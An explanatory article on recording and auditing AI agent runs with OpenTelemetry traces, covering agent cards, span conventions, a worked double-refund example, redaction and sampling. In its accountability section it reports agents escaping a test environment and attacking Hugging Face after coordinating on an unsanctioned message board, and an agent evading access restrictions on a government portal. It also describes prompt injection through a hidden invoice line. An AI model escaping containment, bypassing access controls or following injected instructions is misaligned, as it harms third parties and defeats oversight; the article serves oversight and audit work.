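# Runtime traces as a record of what AI agents did: recording, reading and checking them

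## What a trace records and what a card describes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, usually by calling tools, to finish a task. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a shell that runs commands or a payment service. A runtime trace is a timed record of one run, listing the agent's calls to the model and to tools and what each call returned. Engineers developed traces to find out why software was slow or had broken. Agents can now move money, edit files and log in to other organisations' systems, so auditors, investigators and supervisors have reason to want the same records.

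Companies also publish documents about their models and agents, mostly before deployment. The common kinds are model cards, system cards and agent cards. These documents are static, meaning their text doesn't change with what the agent does.

### The agent loop

Most agents work in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that prints a file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer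 prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

In Bolin's example, a user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness returns the file's text with the same call identifier as the request, so a reader can match the two later. When it finishes, the model reports in a message that it has added the diagram.

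An agent's real output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and its closing message is the model's own description of that change. A single turn of the conversation can include hundreds of tool calls before that message.

The prompt keeps growing because each request to the model contains the whole conversation so far. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) in one call, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. One of these is an encrypted block that preserves information from the earlier conversation in a form the user cannot read. Codex also stores the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. Anyone who wants a full record of a run therefore has to record each step as it happens, and even then some of the information the model used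 remains unreadable.

### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Software leaves several kinds of record, and people use the words for them loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats and libraries many software systems use to produce such records, gives workable definitions. A log is a timestamped message from a program, such as the primer's example of a line from a web server recording that it has started to handle a request for the home page. A log line need not belong to any particular request, and it usually lacks context, such as where the call came from. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A span represents a single piece of work, with a name, a start, an end and any number of attributes, which are named values such as a server's address. A trace is the set of linked spans that record one request's path through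 every service that handled it.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The model or a tool may have been slow, or the agent may have kept retrying a failed call. A metric can show that answers have become slower this week, while the trace of that run shows how much of the 45 seconds each step took.

Two kinds of ID link the spans in a trace. Every span has the trace's ID and its own, and every span except the top one also has the ID of its parent, the step it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives the example of a toy program with three spans that share a trace ID. The times below are in microseconds from the start of the program.

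| Span | Its ID ends in | Parent's ID ends in | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hello` | 5c13 | none | 0 | 486 |
| `hello-greetings` | 6b51 | 5c13 | 103 | 360 |
| `hello-salutations` | e1c2 | 5c13 | 291 | 430 |

`hello` has no parent, so it is the root span, and it covers the whole operation. The other two spans have `hello` as their parent, and both were open at once for 69 microseconds. A plain list of log messages would show the order of events but not which steps were part of which others.

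The end time of `hello-greetings` in this table is a correction. The published example gives 22:52, long after the span's parent has closed, where 18:52 must be meant. Even with this correction, one of the events inside the span comes 24 microseconds after the span ends. These discrepancies matter little in a teaching example, but they are a warning that a span holds whatever times and values the instrumentation (the code that produces spans while a program runs) wrote into it.

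The same goes for a span's status, which can be "unset", "error" or "ok". "Unset" is the default and means that the operation finished without an error. "Ok" means that a developer has explicitly marked it as successful. A payment to the wrong account can finish without an error, and its status would then be "unset".

The spans in a trace can come from different processes, machines and data centres, as long as each service passes the identifiers on to the next. OpenTelemetry calls this context propagation. When one operation queues another to run later, the later operation may have its own trace, and a link between spans can connect the two.

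An agent's run fits this structure well. In OpenTelemetry, the root span is named `invoke_agent`, and under it are a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. For example, a hypothetical agent that pays suppliers' invoices might produce a `chat` span in which the model outputs a call to fetch the invoice, an `execute_tool` span for the fetch, a second `chat` span in which the model outputs a call to make the payment, an `execute_tool` span for the payment, and a last `chat` span for the closing message. By default, these spans record model names, token counts and durations, but not the text of the prompts or the arguments of the tool calls. A record of the full text is called a transcript, and whoever runs the agent has to turn on its capture.

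Tracing of this kind came out of large web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built for its own services. Different teams wrote the parts of such a service, perhaps in different programming languages, and the parts could run on many thousands of machines, so engineers needed help to see how the whole service behaved and why it was slow. Sigelman and colleagues wanted a tool that used little computing time, required no work from application programmers, and ran everywhere. They acknowledged similar earlier systems, Magpie and X-Trace. OpenTelemetry later extended spans to cover model calls and tool calls, with semantic conventions (agreed names) for these spans and their attributes. This part is new, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still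 gives the agent spans the status "Development".

### Model cards, system cards and agent cards

The model card is the oldest of the three. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that whoever releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. They worried that people learned about a model's errors too late. Commercial face recognition, for example, was already in use when researchers found that it made more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

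Mitchell and colleagues' template for a model card covers the developer, date and version; intended and out-of-scope uses; metrics; testing and training data; results, with separate figures for groups defined by traits such as age, sex and skin type; and ethical considerations and caveats. A line on scope can be as specific as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". They meant the card for developers choosing between models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods in it.

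They filled in two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Each of those models does one job, whereas a general-purpose language model does thousands. *EvalCards* (2025) criticises the template because its guidance predates general-purpose models and it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

The companies that train the most capable language models write system cards and publish them around the time of release. A system card typically describes the model and the safeguards around it, and reports tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Customers, outside researchers, regulators and journalists read these cards. There is no common template, so the contents vary between companies and between releases.

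The agent card, by contrast, is meant mainly for other software to read. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 so that agents can hand work to one another, even when different companies built them. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that an agent's operator places a small structured file at a fixed path on its web domain. The file gives the agent's name, description, provider and version, the addresses where it takes requests, how to authenticate, and a list of skills with examples. The A2A documentation calls it a digital "business card". A client agent reads the card to decide whether the skills suit its task and to work out how to connect. The operator writes the card when the agent goes online and can revise it at any time.

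Some fields in a card commit the agent to more specific behavior than the skills do. If a card declares that the agent does not send push notifications, the agent must answer any request for one with a specific error, so a client can test that claim mechanically. Ghumare regards the examples in the skills as closer to product copy than to documentation, because an agent that distributes work reads them when deciding where to send a task. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version of the format, has just five fields (name, description, interfaces, version and skills), and none is for test results. A2A also assumes that the agent behind the card is opaque. The client gets the card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but does not learn the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

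### General claims and particular events

All of these cards make general claims about a model, a model with its safeguards, or a version of an agent, and most of the claims predate the use that a reader cares about. A trace records specific events from one run of one configuration, meaning a given version of the agent with a given model, instructions and tools.

The invoice agent's card might include the claim that the agent pays invoices from approved suppliers, while the trace of one run might include a call to the payment service at 10:14. The card doesn't record individual payments, and traces of customers' runs don't record the developer's intentions, the uses it ruled out or its test results from before release. A reader therefore can't work out the 10:14 payment from the card, or the card from any number of traces. To compare the two, a reader first needs to know which configuration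 produced the trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions have attributes for the agent's name and version and for the model requested, but an application has to fill them in only when it has the information.

A trace also does not explain a run by itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing and related subjects, separates what happened in a run from what influenced its outcome and what evidence supports that outcome. For example, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The survey uses "provenance" for a record of such relations between inputs, steps and outputs. A list of timed steps shows the order of events and which steps are nested inside others, but identifying what influenced or supported the outcome takes more records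 or more work.

### Accountability, incident analysis and oversight

Whether a record is good enough depends on its use. Three uses are common, and they have different requirements.

Accountability concerns who answers for an action, such as who authorised a payment. The span for the payment shows that the agent called the payment service, but not that anyone with the authority to spend the money had agreed. A 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine lists what a security team would need, including a unique identity for the agent, a named owner, an approval record and a mapping to the agent's credentials. Agents that work through shared service accounts or borrowed user logins make attribution difficult. The article also recommends that a separate policy layer make and record each authorisation decision, with the version of the policy in force, so that the evidence does not rely on the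 model's own reasoning.

Incident analysis starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to find the step that caused it. If the invoice was forged, the fault might lie in the tool that fetched it, in a note the agent had stored in memory weeks before, or in the model's decision to skip a check. A record without content would show that all these steps took place, but not which one was at fault. The cause can also lie in another agent's run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to join the attack. To analyse an incident like this, investigators need the messages between agents as much as the steps each agent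 took.

Oversight differs in that the run is still going, and someone must decide whether to stop it. Speed matters more here than completeness, because even a perfect trace is too late if it arrives the next morning. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems through the anonymity network Tor and contained the incident within an hour. It also reports that an OpenAI agent researching government spending got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, did not hear of it until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Whoever decides to stop a run must also be able to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel the actions it has already queued.

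The article ends with an exercise that an organisation can try without buying anything. The organisation picks one agent in production and one consequential action it took last week, then uses existing records to establish who the agent was, what it could do at that moment, why the action was permitted, what influenced it and in what order things happened.

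## Recording a run with OpenTelemetry's conventions

An organisation can reconstruct last week's payment only if code recorded the steps as the agent took them, under names that someone who didn't build the agent can understand. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define the names but don't record anything. Whoever builds the agent, or the framework underneath it, has to write or install the instrumentation, and any step it doesn't cover will be missing from the trace.

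### The spans of a run

The `gen_ai.operation.name` attribute identifies the type of each span, and the span's name usually starts with that attribute's value, as in `chat gpt-4` for a call to GPT-4.

A `create_agent` span records the creation of an agent. OpenTelemetry intends it mainly for remote services, where a developer registers an agent once, with a name, a model and instructions, and then calls it many times. The agent may have been registered months before the run under investigation, in a different trace, so a reader needs the agent's ID, which both traces can include, to match them.

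The `invoke_agent` span, which covers a whole run, can have one of two kinds. `CLIENT` usually means a call to another process, and `INTERNAL` means work inside the program's own process. In OpenTelemetry's examples, an agent on a remote service such as AWS Bedrock Agents gets a client span, and an agent built with LangChain or CrewAI, frameworks that run inside the application, gets an internal one. An internal agent's model and tool calls pass through the application, so its instrumentation can record them. A remote agent's calls happen on the provider's machines, so the caller's trace may contain nothing below the `invoke_agent` span unless the provider supplies its own spans.

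`invoke_workflow` is for a process whose order a developer has fixed in code, possibly with several agents among the steps. If an investigator sees a payment follow an approval check under an `invoke_workflow` span, the code probably put the check there. Under an `invoke_agent` span, the model usually chose the order and might skip the check next time. The `plan` operation is for planning steps. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that none of these spans exposes a model's private reasoning.

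For model calls, some providers' interfaces use `generate_content` or `text_completion` instead of `chat`. Embeddings (turning text into numbers for search) and retrieval from a document store have their own operations. The name of an `execute_tool` span should include the tool's name.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs and data. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP, which define a client span on the agent's side and a server span on the tool's side. Context propagation lets the server's span join the client's trace, but only if both sides are instrumented. Wang warns against assuming that every MCP implementation emits these spans.

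### Required, conditional, recommended and opt-in

OpenTelemetry gives every attribute one of four requirement levels, which determine what a reader can expect in a record from an agent with default settings. The table sorts the main attributes by the levels given in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its conventions for agent spans.

| Level | Duty of the instrumentation | Main attributes |
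|---|---|---|
| Required | Always record it | Operation name; provider name (on model and agent spans) |
| Conditionally required | Record it when the stated condition holds | Agent ID, name, version and description; conversation ID; model requested; error type, if the step failed |
| Recommended | Record it by default if it is easy to get | Model that responded; input and output tokens; reasons the model stopped; response ID; settings such as temperature; server address |
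| Opt-in | Record it only if the user turns it on | Input and output messages; system instructions; tool definitions; tool arguments and results |

The provider name is a required attribute, but it can be wrong because it is based on the best information available to the instrumentation. Azure OpenAI, Gemini and various hosting platforms accept requests through OpenAI's client libraries, so instrumentation of such a library might record `openai` when another company served the model. OpenTelemetry suggests using the server's address and the request and response model names to identify the actual system.

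The conditions on the next level are loose. A record can conform even if the developer never gave the agent a version number, though the record would then be hard to match with a published card. A conforming record can also lack a conversation ID, since developers may have to add the ID with their own code when their application manages the conversation history itself.

Two attributes record the model's name. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name the application asked for, such as `gpt-4`, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613`. The response name is more useful for finding the right system card, because a provider can serve different dated versions under one general name. However, recording it is only recommended, whereas the requested name is conditionally required.

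Tool definitions list the tools the model could have called, each with a description and its parameters. Because the list can be long, OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default. A default trace therefore shows which tools an agent used, but not which ones it could have used but didn't.

Tool arguments and results are opt-in as well, and they can appear in two places. One is the chat history on the `chat` span, which in OpenTelemetry's example includes a call to a weather tool with the argument "Paris" and the tool's answer, "rainy, 57°F". The other is the `execute_tool` span, which has its own attributes for the arguments and the result. Products can differ from these defaults. Sentry's *AI agent observability* lists a tool's input and output among the contents of a tool span, and the prompt and response among those of a model span. Inspecting a real span shows whether a product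 has recorded the text. Whether to capture it is a question of privacy and cost that belongs in the recording policy.

### A refund in eight spans

Suppose a customer of a travel company asks for a refund of €480. The company's support agent looks up the booking and calls a refund tool, which doesn't respond within five seconds. The agent calls the tool again, gets a confirmation, and writes to the customer that the company has refunded €480. The customer then receives €480 twice.

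This invented run would produce the following trace, with times in seconds from the start.

```
invoke_agent refund_support         0.0–14.2   8,780 in, 465 out
├── chat                            0.0–2.1    1,850 in, 120 out
├── execute_tool look_up_booking    2.1–2.5
├── chat                            2.5–5.1    2,140 in,  95 out
├── execute_tool issue_refund       5.1–10.1   error: timeout
├── chat                           10.1–12.1   2,310 in,  90 out
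├── execute_tool issue_refund      12.1–12.9
└── chat                           12.9–14.2   2,480 in, 160 out
```

The default attributes are enough to explain why the customer waited. The four model calls took 8.0 seconds and the three tool calls took 6.2. The refund call that timed out took 5.0 seconds, more than a third of the run. The order of the spans also shows that the second refund call followed a model call, so the model probably requested the retry, rather than the tool's own code repeating the call automatically.

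Because the prompt grows with each call, the run's 8,780 input tokens include much of the same text four times, and the longest prompt was only 2,480 tokens. The conventions also recommend token counts on the `invoke_agent` span. If the instrumentation puts the run's total there, as in this tree, a query that adds up all eight spans will return 17,560 input tokens, twice the true number. Tokens that the provider read from a cache have their own attribute, but the input count should already include them, so adding the two would double-count the cached tokens.

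The token counts also let a reader estimate the length of each tool result. The second prompt is 290 tokens longer than the first, and the model's first response was 120 tokens. If the harness added that response to the prompt in full, the booking record took up about 170 tokens. By the same subtraction, the timeout message took about 75 tokens and the refund confirmation about 80. These estimates suggest that the tool returned something short after the second call, but they don't show what it was.

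The default trace omits much of what an investigator would want, including the amount, the booking and the agent's message to the customer. It doesn't show whether the two refund calls had the same arguments or whether the agent sent an idempotency key, an identifier that payment services often accept so that they can recognise a repeated request and pay only once. Since tool definitions are opt-in, the trace also doesn't show whether the agent had a tool for checking the status of a refund and failed to use it.

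The most serious problem is that most readers of this trace would count one refund when there were two. The trace shows one refund call that failed with `timeout` and one that ended without an error. `timeout` records only that the agent's program stopped waiting, and the payment service completed the first request after that. The `invoke_agent` span ended normally, so a list of failed runs would leave this run out.

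With content capture turned on, the arguments would show two requests for €480 on the same booking, neither with an idempotency key, and the last message would show that the agent reported a single refund. An attentive reader would then suspect a double payment but couldn't prove it from the agent's records, because the first call returned nothing that the instrumentation could capture.

Proof that the first refund went through has to come from the payment service's own log or from a server span on the refund tool's side. If the tool ran behind an instrumented MCP server and the agent's program passed on the trace's ID, the trace might contain a ninth span that began at about 5.1 seconds and ended without an error at, say, 10.7. A server span that succeeds after its caller has timed out is strong evidence that the refund went through.

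The number of tool spans can also differ from the number of actions. A client library can retry a failed request inside a single `execute_tool` span, so a customer could get two refunds when the trace shows only one refund call. One call can also produce two spans if a developer adds instrumentation around a framework that already has its own. In the refund trace, the two refund spans don't overlap and a model call separates them, so they are probably not duplicate records of one call.

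### From the first working group to late 2026

OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI began in April 2024. An early version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, which had the status "Experimental", described each request to a model as a single client span.

Later versions renamed some attributes and extended what the conventions cover. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and gathered the conversation into the message attributes described above. The versions after it added conventions for MCP and a standard event for attaching an evaluator's score to a response. According to Greptime (2026), a database company that tracked the changes, version 1.41 introduced `invoke_workflow`, counts of reasoning tokens and metrics for streamed responses. It also split `invoke_agent` into client and internal forms and required the name of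 an `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name.

The project then moved this work out of its main conventions and into a separate repository. It created the repository on 5 May 2026, and Wang dates the move to June, with version 1.42 of the main conventions. The old pages now hold only a notice that the material has moved and that OpenTelemetry no longer maintains it there. The old repository marks the definitions as deprecated only because they moved, so a `gen_ai` attribute with that label may still be current, and the new repository is the place to check its definition.

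Most of the published evidence indicates that the conventions are not yet stable, which in OpenTelemetry's usage would mean that users could rely on the names not changing. Greptime found in May 2026 that they were still in development, with no public timeline for stability. Business Tech Navigator reported that the working group had released a stable specification from the new repository, but when Wang checked that repository on 21 August, after the supposed release, its status was "Development" and it had no official release. On 8 October, Fngi (2026) still described the conventions as not formally stable in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, part of a series on monitoring agents.

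It seems most likely that the conventions were still in development in autumn 2026 and that the report of a stable release was mistaken. If so, a contract or card that promises conformity with "the stable OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions" refers to something that doesn't exist. Such a promise is precise only if it names the version, or for the new repository the exact revision, and lists the attributes that matter. A few attributes on these spans are stable, namely the error type and the server's address and port, but they come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions for all software.

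### Comparing records across years

Someone investigating a slow change in an agent's behaviour will need records from before and after several of these revisions. Suppose the travel company wants to know whether its agent repeats refund calls more often than it did two years ago. A search for spans named `execute_tool issue_refund` will find the recent calls but may miss older ones, because their names might not include the tool. The search would then show an apparent rise in refund calls that comes partly or entirely from the change in naming.

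The same problem arises between tools in a single year. Anhaia, in *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026*, describes a dashboard that filters on `gen_ai.request.model` and loses 40% of its spans because one software kit records the model as `llm.model_name`. By his count, kits that claim to follow the conventions disagree on six of the most-used attributes. Fngi notes that such a query returns fewer results without raising an error, which matters most for accountability. An auditor who asks for every run on a withdrawn model and gets an empty list can't tell from the list whether there were no such runs or the spans used another name.

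OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that instrumentation that used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep emitting that version by default. A user can switch to the newest supported version by adding `gen_ai_latest_experimental` to the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. This rule stops an upgrade from breaking existing dashboards, but it also means that a record's date doesn't reveal which version it follows. Two services in one company can emit different names on the same day if only one team has set the variable.

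Changes in meaning are harder to spot than changes of name. The early conventions let instrumentation capture prompts and answers as long as users could turn this off, but under the current ones users have to turn it on. A 2024 trace without text might therefore come from a team that switched capture off, while a 2026 trace without text may only mean that nobody changed the default. The conventions also once required all model calls to be client spans, so a count of client spans in old data could include calls to models that ran inside the application.

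Fngi recommends that teams treat attribute names as a versioned contract, convert them to one form on export, and regularly check that dashboards cover the data they should. Anhaia renames the attributes on export with about 20 lines of code. For records that might serve as evidence, it would be safer to keep the original names as well, because renaming alters the record and a mistake in that step would affect every later trace.

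Each record also needs to identify the version of the conventions it follows, which OpenTelemetry data can do with a schema URL. The new repository may not offer one yet. An undated copy of its front page has only "TODO" under the schema URL heading. Until it does, an organisation has to keep its own log of its instrumentation versions and the value of the opt-in variable for as long as it keeps the traces.

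### Checking instrumentation with Weaver

OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can catch some of these errors before the agent goes into use. It reads machine-readable definitions of spans and attributes. According to a post on the Dynatrace Community forum, Weaver can generate code from these definitions, and its "live-check" compares them with the telemetry that a program emits during automated tests. The new repository uses Weaver to manage its dependence on OpenTelemetry's main conventions. It also contains reference implementations, with a compliance table for Python.

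Checking a trace against the definitions can find a misspelt attribute or a number stored as text. It can't show that a value is true or reveal a tool call that never produced a span. The refund trace could pass this check and still lead a reader to count one refund.

Writing the instrumentation takes a lot of work, because each framework has its own structure and changes often. An engineer has to find the points where code can observe each step, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it up to date. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) described an attempt to give much of this work to a team of AI agents. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the instrumentation and use Weaver to check the telemetry it emits. Engineers review the plan and the finished code.

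If this works, more frameworks will have instrumentation sooner. Human review will also matter more, because agents will be writing the code that records what other agents do. Weaver can check whether the names are right, but reviewers still have to check whether the code misses a step, for instance by recording a tool call and its automatic retries as one span.

### Products that emit and read the spans

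Several agent products can produce OpenTelemetry traces, though most need some setup. El Bruno's *The Aspire Demo We Didn't Get to Show Live* (2026) walks through a small agent built with Microsoft Agent Framework. The user asks what a workshop lesson is about, and the model calls one tool, `get_lesson_topic`, before it answers. The developer writes only one call to start the agent, and the framework runs the loop. The steps appear as traces, logs and metrics in Aspire, a standalone dashboard. Agents on Microsoft's hosted platform, Foundry, can also send their model calls, tool calls and handoffs as a single trace. According to Elastic's *AI agent observability for Microsoft Foundry*, the setup consists of OpenTelemetry's software development kit and two environment variables.

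OpenAI's Agents SDK has its own tracing interface, which a developer has to connect to OpenTelemetry. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* describes a custom connector and two open-source ones. Of the open-source connectors, OpenTelemetry's follows the conventions for model spans, but Grafana Labs uses the other, OpenInference, in its example. A reader therefore has to find out which connector produced a trace to know what to search for in it.

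Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exports traces once the user sets several environment variables, one of which still has "beta" in its name. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* describes how to send these traces to a gateway, a service that passes requests between agents and models. The gateway records each model request, and Claude Code's spans add the commands that ran on the user's machine. With both, an engineer can find out which command took up most of a session. Snowflake doesn't collect the agent's own spans by default, so a company that sets up only the gateway gets only the records of model requests.

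Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells a gateway, also acknowledges that a gateway can't record local tools, planning, or any request that bypasses it. He declines to claim that TrueFoundry's own agent harness emits the latest conventions. He notes that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, because the shared transport format doesn't specify the names used inside it.

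The products that receive traces add their own expectations. Sentry groups all model calls under the operation `gen_ai.request`, where the conventions use `chat`. In its example, one agent hands work to another through a tool call, and the second agent's whole run is nested under that tool's span. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reports that the monitoring company Honeycomb built its support on version 1.40.0 of the conventions, one version before they separated the client and internal forms of `invoke_agent`. Honeycomb also requires a conversation ID and an agent name on agent spans, although the conventions require them only under certain conditions. If the travel company's instrumentation left out the conversation ID, the refund trace could conform to the conventions, but Honeycomb would still be unable to group it with the customer's later complaint.

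## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

The travel company's default trace didn't show the amount of either refund, because nobody had turned on text capture. Before anything goes wrong, a company has to decide how much text to record, which runs to keep and when to delete them. It can't fill the gaps by running the agent again, since the booking may have changed and a language model can answer the same prompt differently.

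### Prompts, answers and tool results

OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for the text of a run. They can leave it out (the default), write it into span attributes, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span.

There are privacy, security and cost reasons to leave the text out. A support agent's prompts contain customers' names, bookings and complaints. A coding agent that prints a configuration file may put a password into its next prompt. Each copy in the tracing system is another place this information can leak from. The people who read tracing dashboards are also often engineers looking for slow steps, and they don't need to see customers' messages.

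With this choice, the company can later tell that the agent read a document, but not what the document contained. This matters most when the text caused the action. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a hidden line instructing any AI agent to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. The payment service's log would record the payment, and the default trace would record the call that fetched the invoice. The hidden line would appear only in the captured result, which is especially important if the attacker has since replaced the file.

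Text recorded on the spans is the easiest to read, because each prompt appears beside its timing and token counts. OpenTelemetry recommends this option where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, for example before an agent goes into production. In VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, one setting adds full prompts, system instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's walkthrough for this setting also starts a dashboard that needs no login, which OpenTelemetry describes as a convenience for local development. A team that copied both settings to a shared server would expose every prompt to anyone who could reach that server.

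For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the instructions, inputs and outputs separately and keeping references to them in the spans. The company can then give engineers the spans, let only a few investigators open the text, and delete the text sooner than the spans. The conventions describe a hook for this, which runs the company's own code. The code receives the span and its text, uploads the text and writes the reference.

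Under this arrangement, the agent runs more slowly if it waits for each upload. If the upload happens in the background instead, a crash can destroy the text of the steps that led to it. The conventions have no common format for the references yet, only a "TODO", so a company that gives its traces to an outside investigator must explain how to follow the references, as well as grant access to the second store.

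When an agent searches a document store, instrumentation can record just the identifiers and relevance scores of the documents returned. This takes little space and keeps the text out of the trace, but an investigator can see what the agent read only if the store still has the same versions.

### What redaction and truncation destroy

A company can also redact selected values, such as card numbers, or truncate long text before storing it. The conventions allow both, and the upload hook can change the messages before the instrumentation writes them to the span. A hook could therefore store the full text with restricted access and leave a redacted version on the span.

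How much evidence redaction destroys depends on what replaces the value. A reader can tell that the travel company's two refund calls were duplicates because both named the same booking and amount. If a filter replaces every booking number with "[REMOVED]", the reader can no longer tell whether the calls concerned one booking or two. If the filter instead replaces each number with a code computed from the number and a secret key, the same booking always gets the same code. The reader can then see that the calls match without learning whose booking it was, and the company can check a suspected match by recomputing the code. EU data-protection law still generally treats coded records as personal data while the company can link them back to a person.

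Filters can delete too much or too little. One that looks for 16-digit numbers may delete invoice references along with card numbers, and miss a password typed in the middle of a sentence. One that removes email addresses would remove the address to which a manipulated agent had sent customers' files, which may be the fact an investigator needs most. Replacing deleted text with a visible placeholder at least shows that the model received something at that point, whereas deleting it silently leaves a record of a prompt that the model never received.

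Truncation removes text by its position, regardless of its importance. Keeping only the first 1,000 characters of each message preserves the letterhead on a supplier's invoice but may lose the total at the bottom, or an instruction hidden on page 12. Dropping the oldest messages can lose the customer's original request. Under OpenTelemetry, instrumentation that truncates messages should leave their data structure intact, so a shortened record still opens normally and may not look damaged. The product that receives the trace may also have a size limit and cut the text again.

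A company that truncates text can reduce the loss by recording the original length and a hash, a short code computed from the full text that changes if the text does. If the supplier later produces the invoice, the company can use the hash to check whether the agent read the same version. If nobody has a copy, the missing text can't be recovered from the hash.

### Estimating the storage

The refund run used 8,780 input tokens and 465 output tokens, or 9,245 in total. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so storing the full text of the run would take about 37 kB. If the company's agent handles 200,000 runs of this size a month, the text takes up 7.4 GB a month, or 89 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop. The true figure would be somewhat higher because this leaves out the formatting around each message and the extra copies of arguments and results on the tool spans.

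Much of the 37 kB is the same text stored again with each model call. The last prompt (2,480 tokens) and the final answer (160 tokens) contain nearly all the text of the run, about 10.6 kB. Storing each message once would therefore take only 2.1 GB a month.

Repeating earlier messages in every recorded prompt takes up a lot of storage in long runs. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 model calls, starting with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and adding 500 tokens at every step. Its last prompt has 101,500 tokens, or about 0.4 MB of text, but its 200 prompts add up to 10.35 million tokens, or about 41 MB. For 200,000 such runs a month, recording full prompts on every span would take 8.3 TB, while storing each message once would take 81 GB.

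A separate store can keep one copy of each message, while each `chat` span lists the messages that made up its prompt. The lists have to be exact because a reader can't assume that a prompt contained every earlier message. A harness can drop or summarise earlier messages during a run, as Codex does when a conversation gets too long.

### Choosing which runs to keep

Sampling means keeping the traces of only some runs. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* gives the usual argument for it, that if most requests succeed at an acceptable speed, engineers don't need every trace to understand how a system behaves. This argument is good when the goal is to find out why a service is slow, but much weaker when the goal is accountability, because a customer who complains about a refund wants to know about one particular run.

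The volumes also differ. The example service in *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, by the tracing software vendor Uptrace, handles 50,000 requests a minute, while the travel company's 200,000 runs a month are fewer than five a minute. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends sampling mainly above a few hundred traces a second, and advises against it when volume is low, when retention rules require full capture, or when the traces cover calls to language models and agents.

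#### Deciding at the start of a run

In head sampling, the program decides whether to keep a trace when the run begins, before it is clear whether the run will fail or what it will cost. The usual method keeps a fixed percentage of traces and treats each trace's ID as a random number, so that separate services make the same decision about the same trace. Honeycomb explains that in OpenTelemetry, the program never creates spans for a trace it drops, so nobody can recover them later.

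Suppose that 20 of the travel company's 200,000 monthly runs contain a double refund, and that the company keeps 1% of runs at random. The chance that it keeps at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, it would have to keep about 14% of all runs.

If the sample happened to include a double refund, the company would also overestimate how often they occur. One among the 2,000 kept runs would suggest 100 a month, five times the true number. When a customer complains, there is a 1% chance that the company kept the run in question, however many months of samples it has.

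Some companies sample their traces without knowing it. According to Uptrace, OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default, through a setting called `parentbased_always_on`. The `parentbased` part means that a service follows the sampling decision of the service that called it. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends this kind of rule because it prevents broken traces, in which some services record a request and others don't. But if a website passes customers' questions to the agent and keeps only 1% of its own traces, the agent's program will also drop the other 99%, even though nobody set the agent to sample. The team that runs the agent therefore has to check the sampling settings of every service upstream of it.

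#### Deciding at the end of a run

Tail sampling means deciding whether to keep a trace after most or all of its spans have arrived. This usually happens in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a separate program that receives spans from applications and passes them on. The Collector can then keep every run that contains an error, took too long or used a particular tool.

This takes more resources to run, because the Collector has to hold the spans until it decides. A web request may last a second, but an agent can work for hours. If the Collector decides after a fixed wait, it may drop the trace before a harmful step late in the run. If it crashes while waiting, it loses the spans it was holding.

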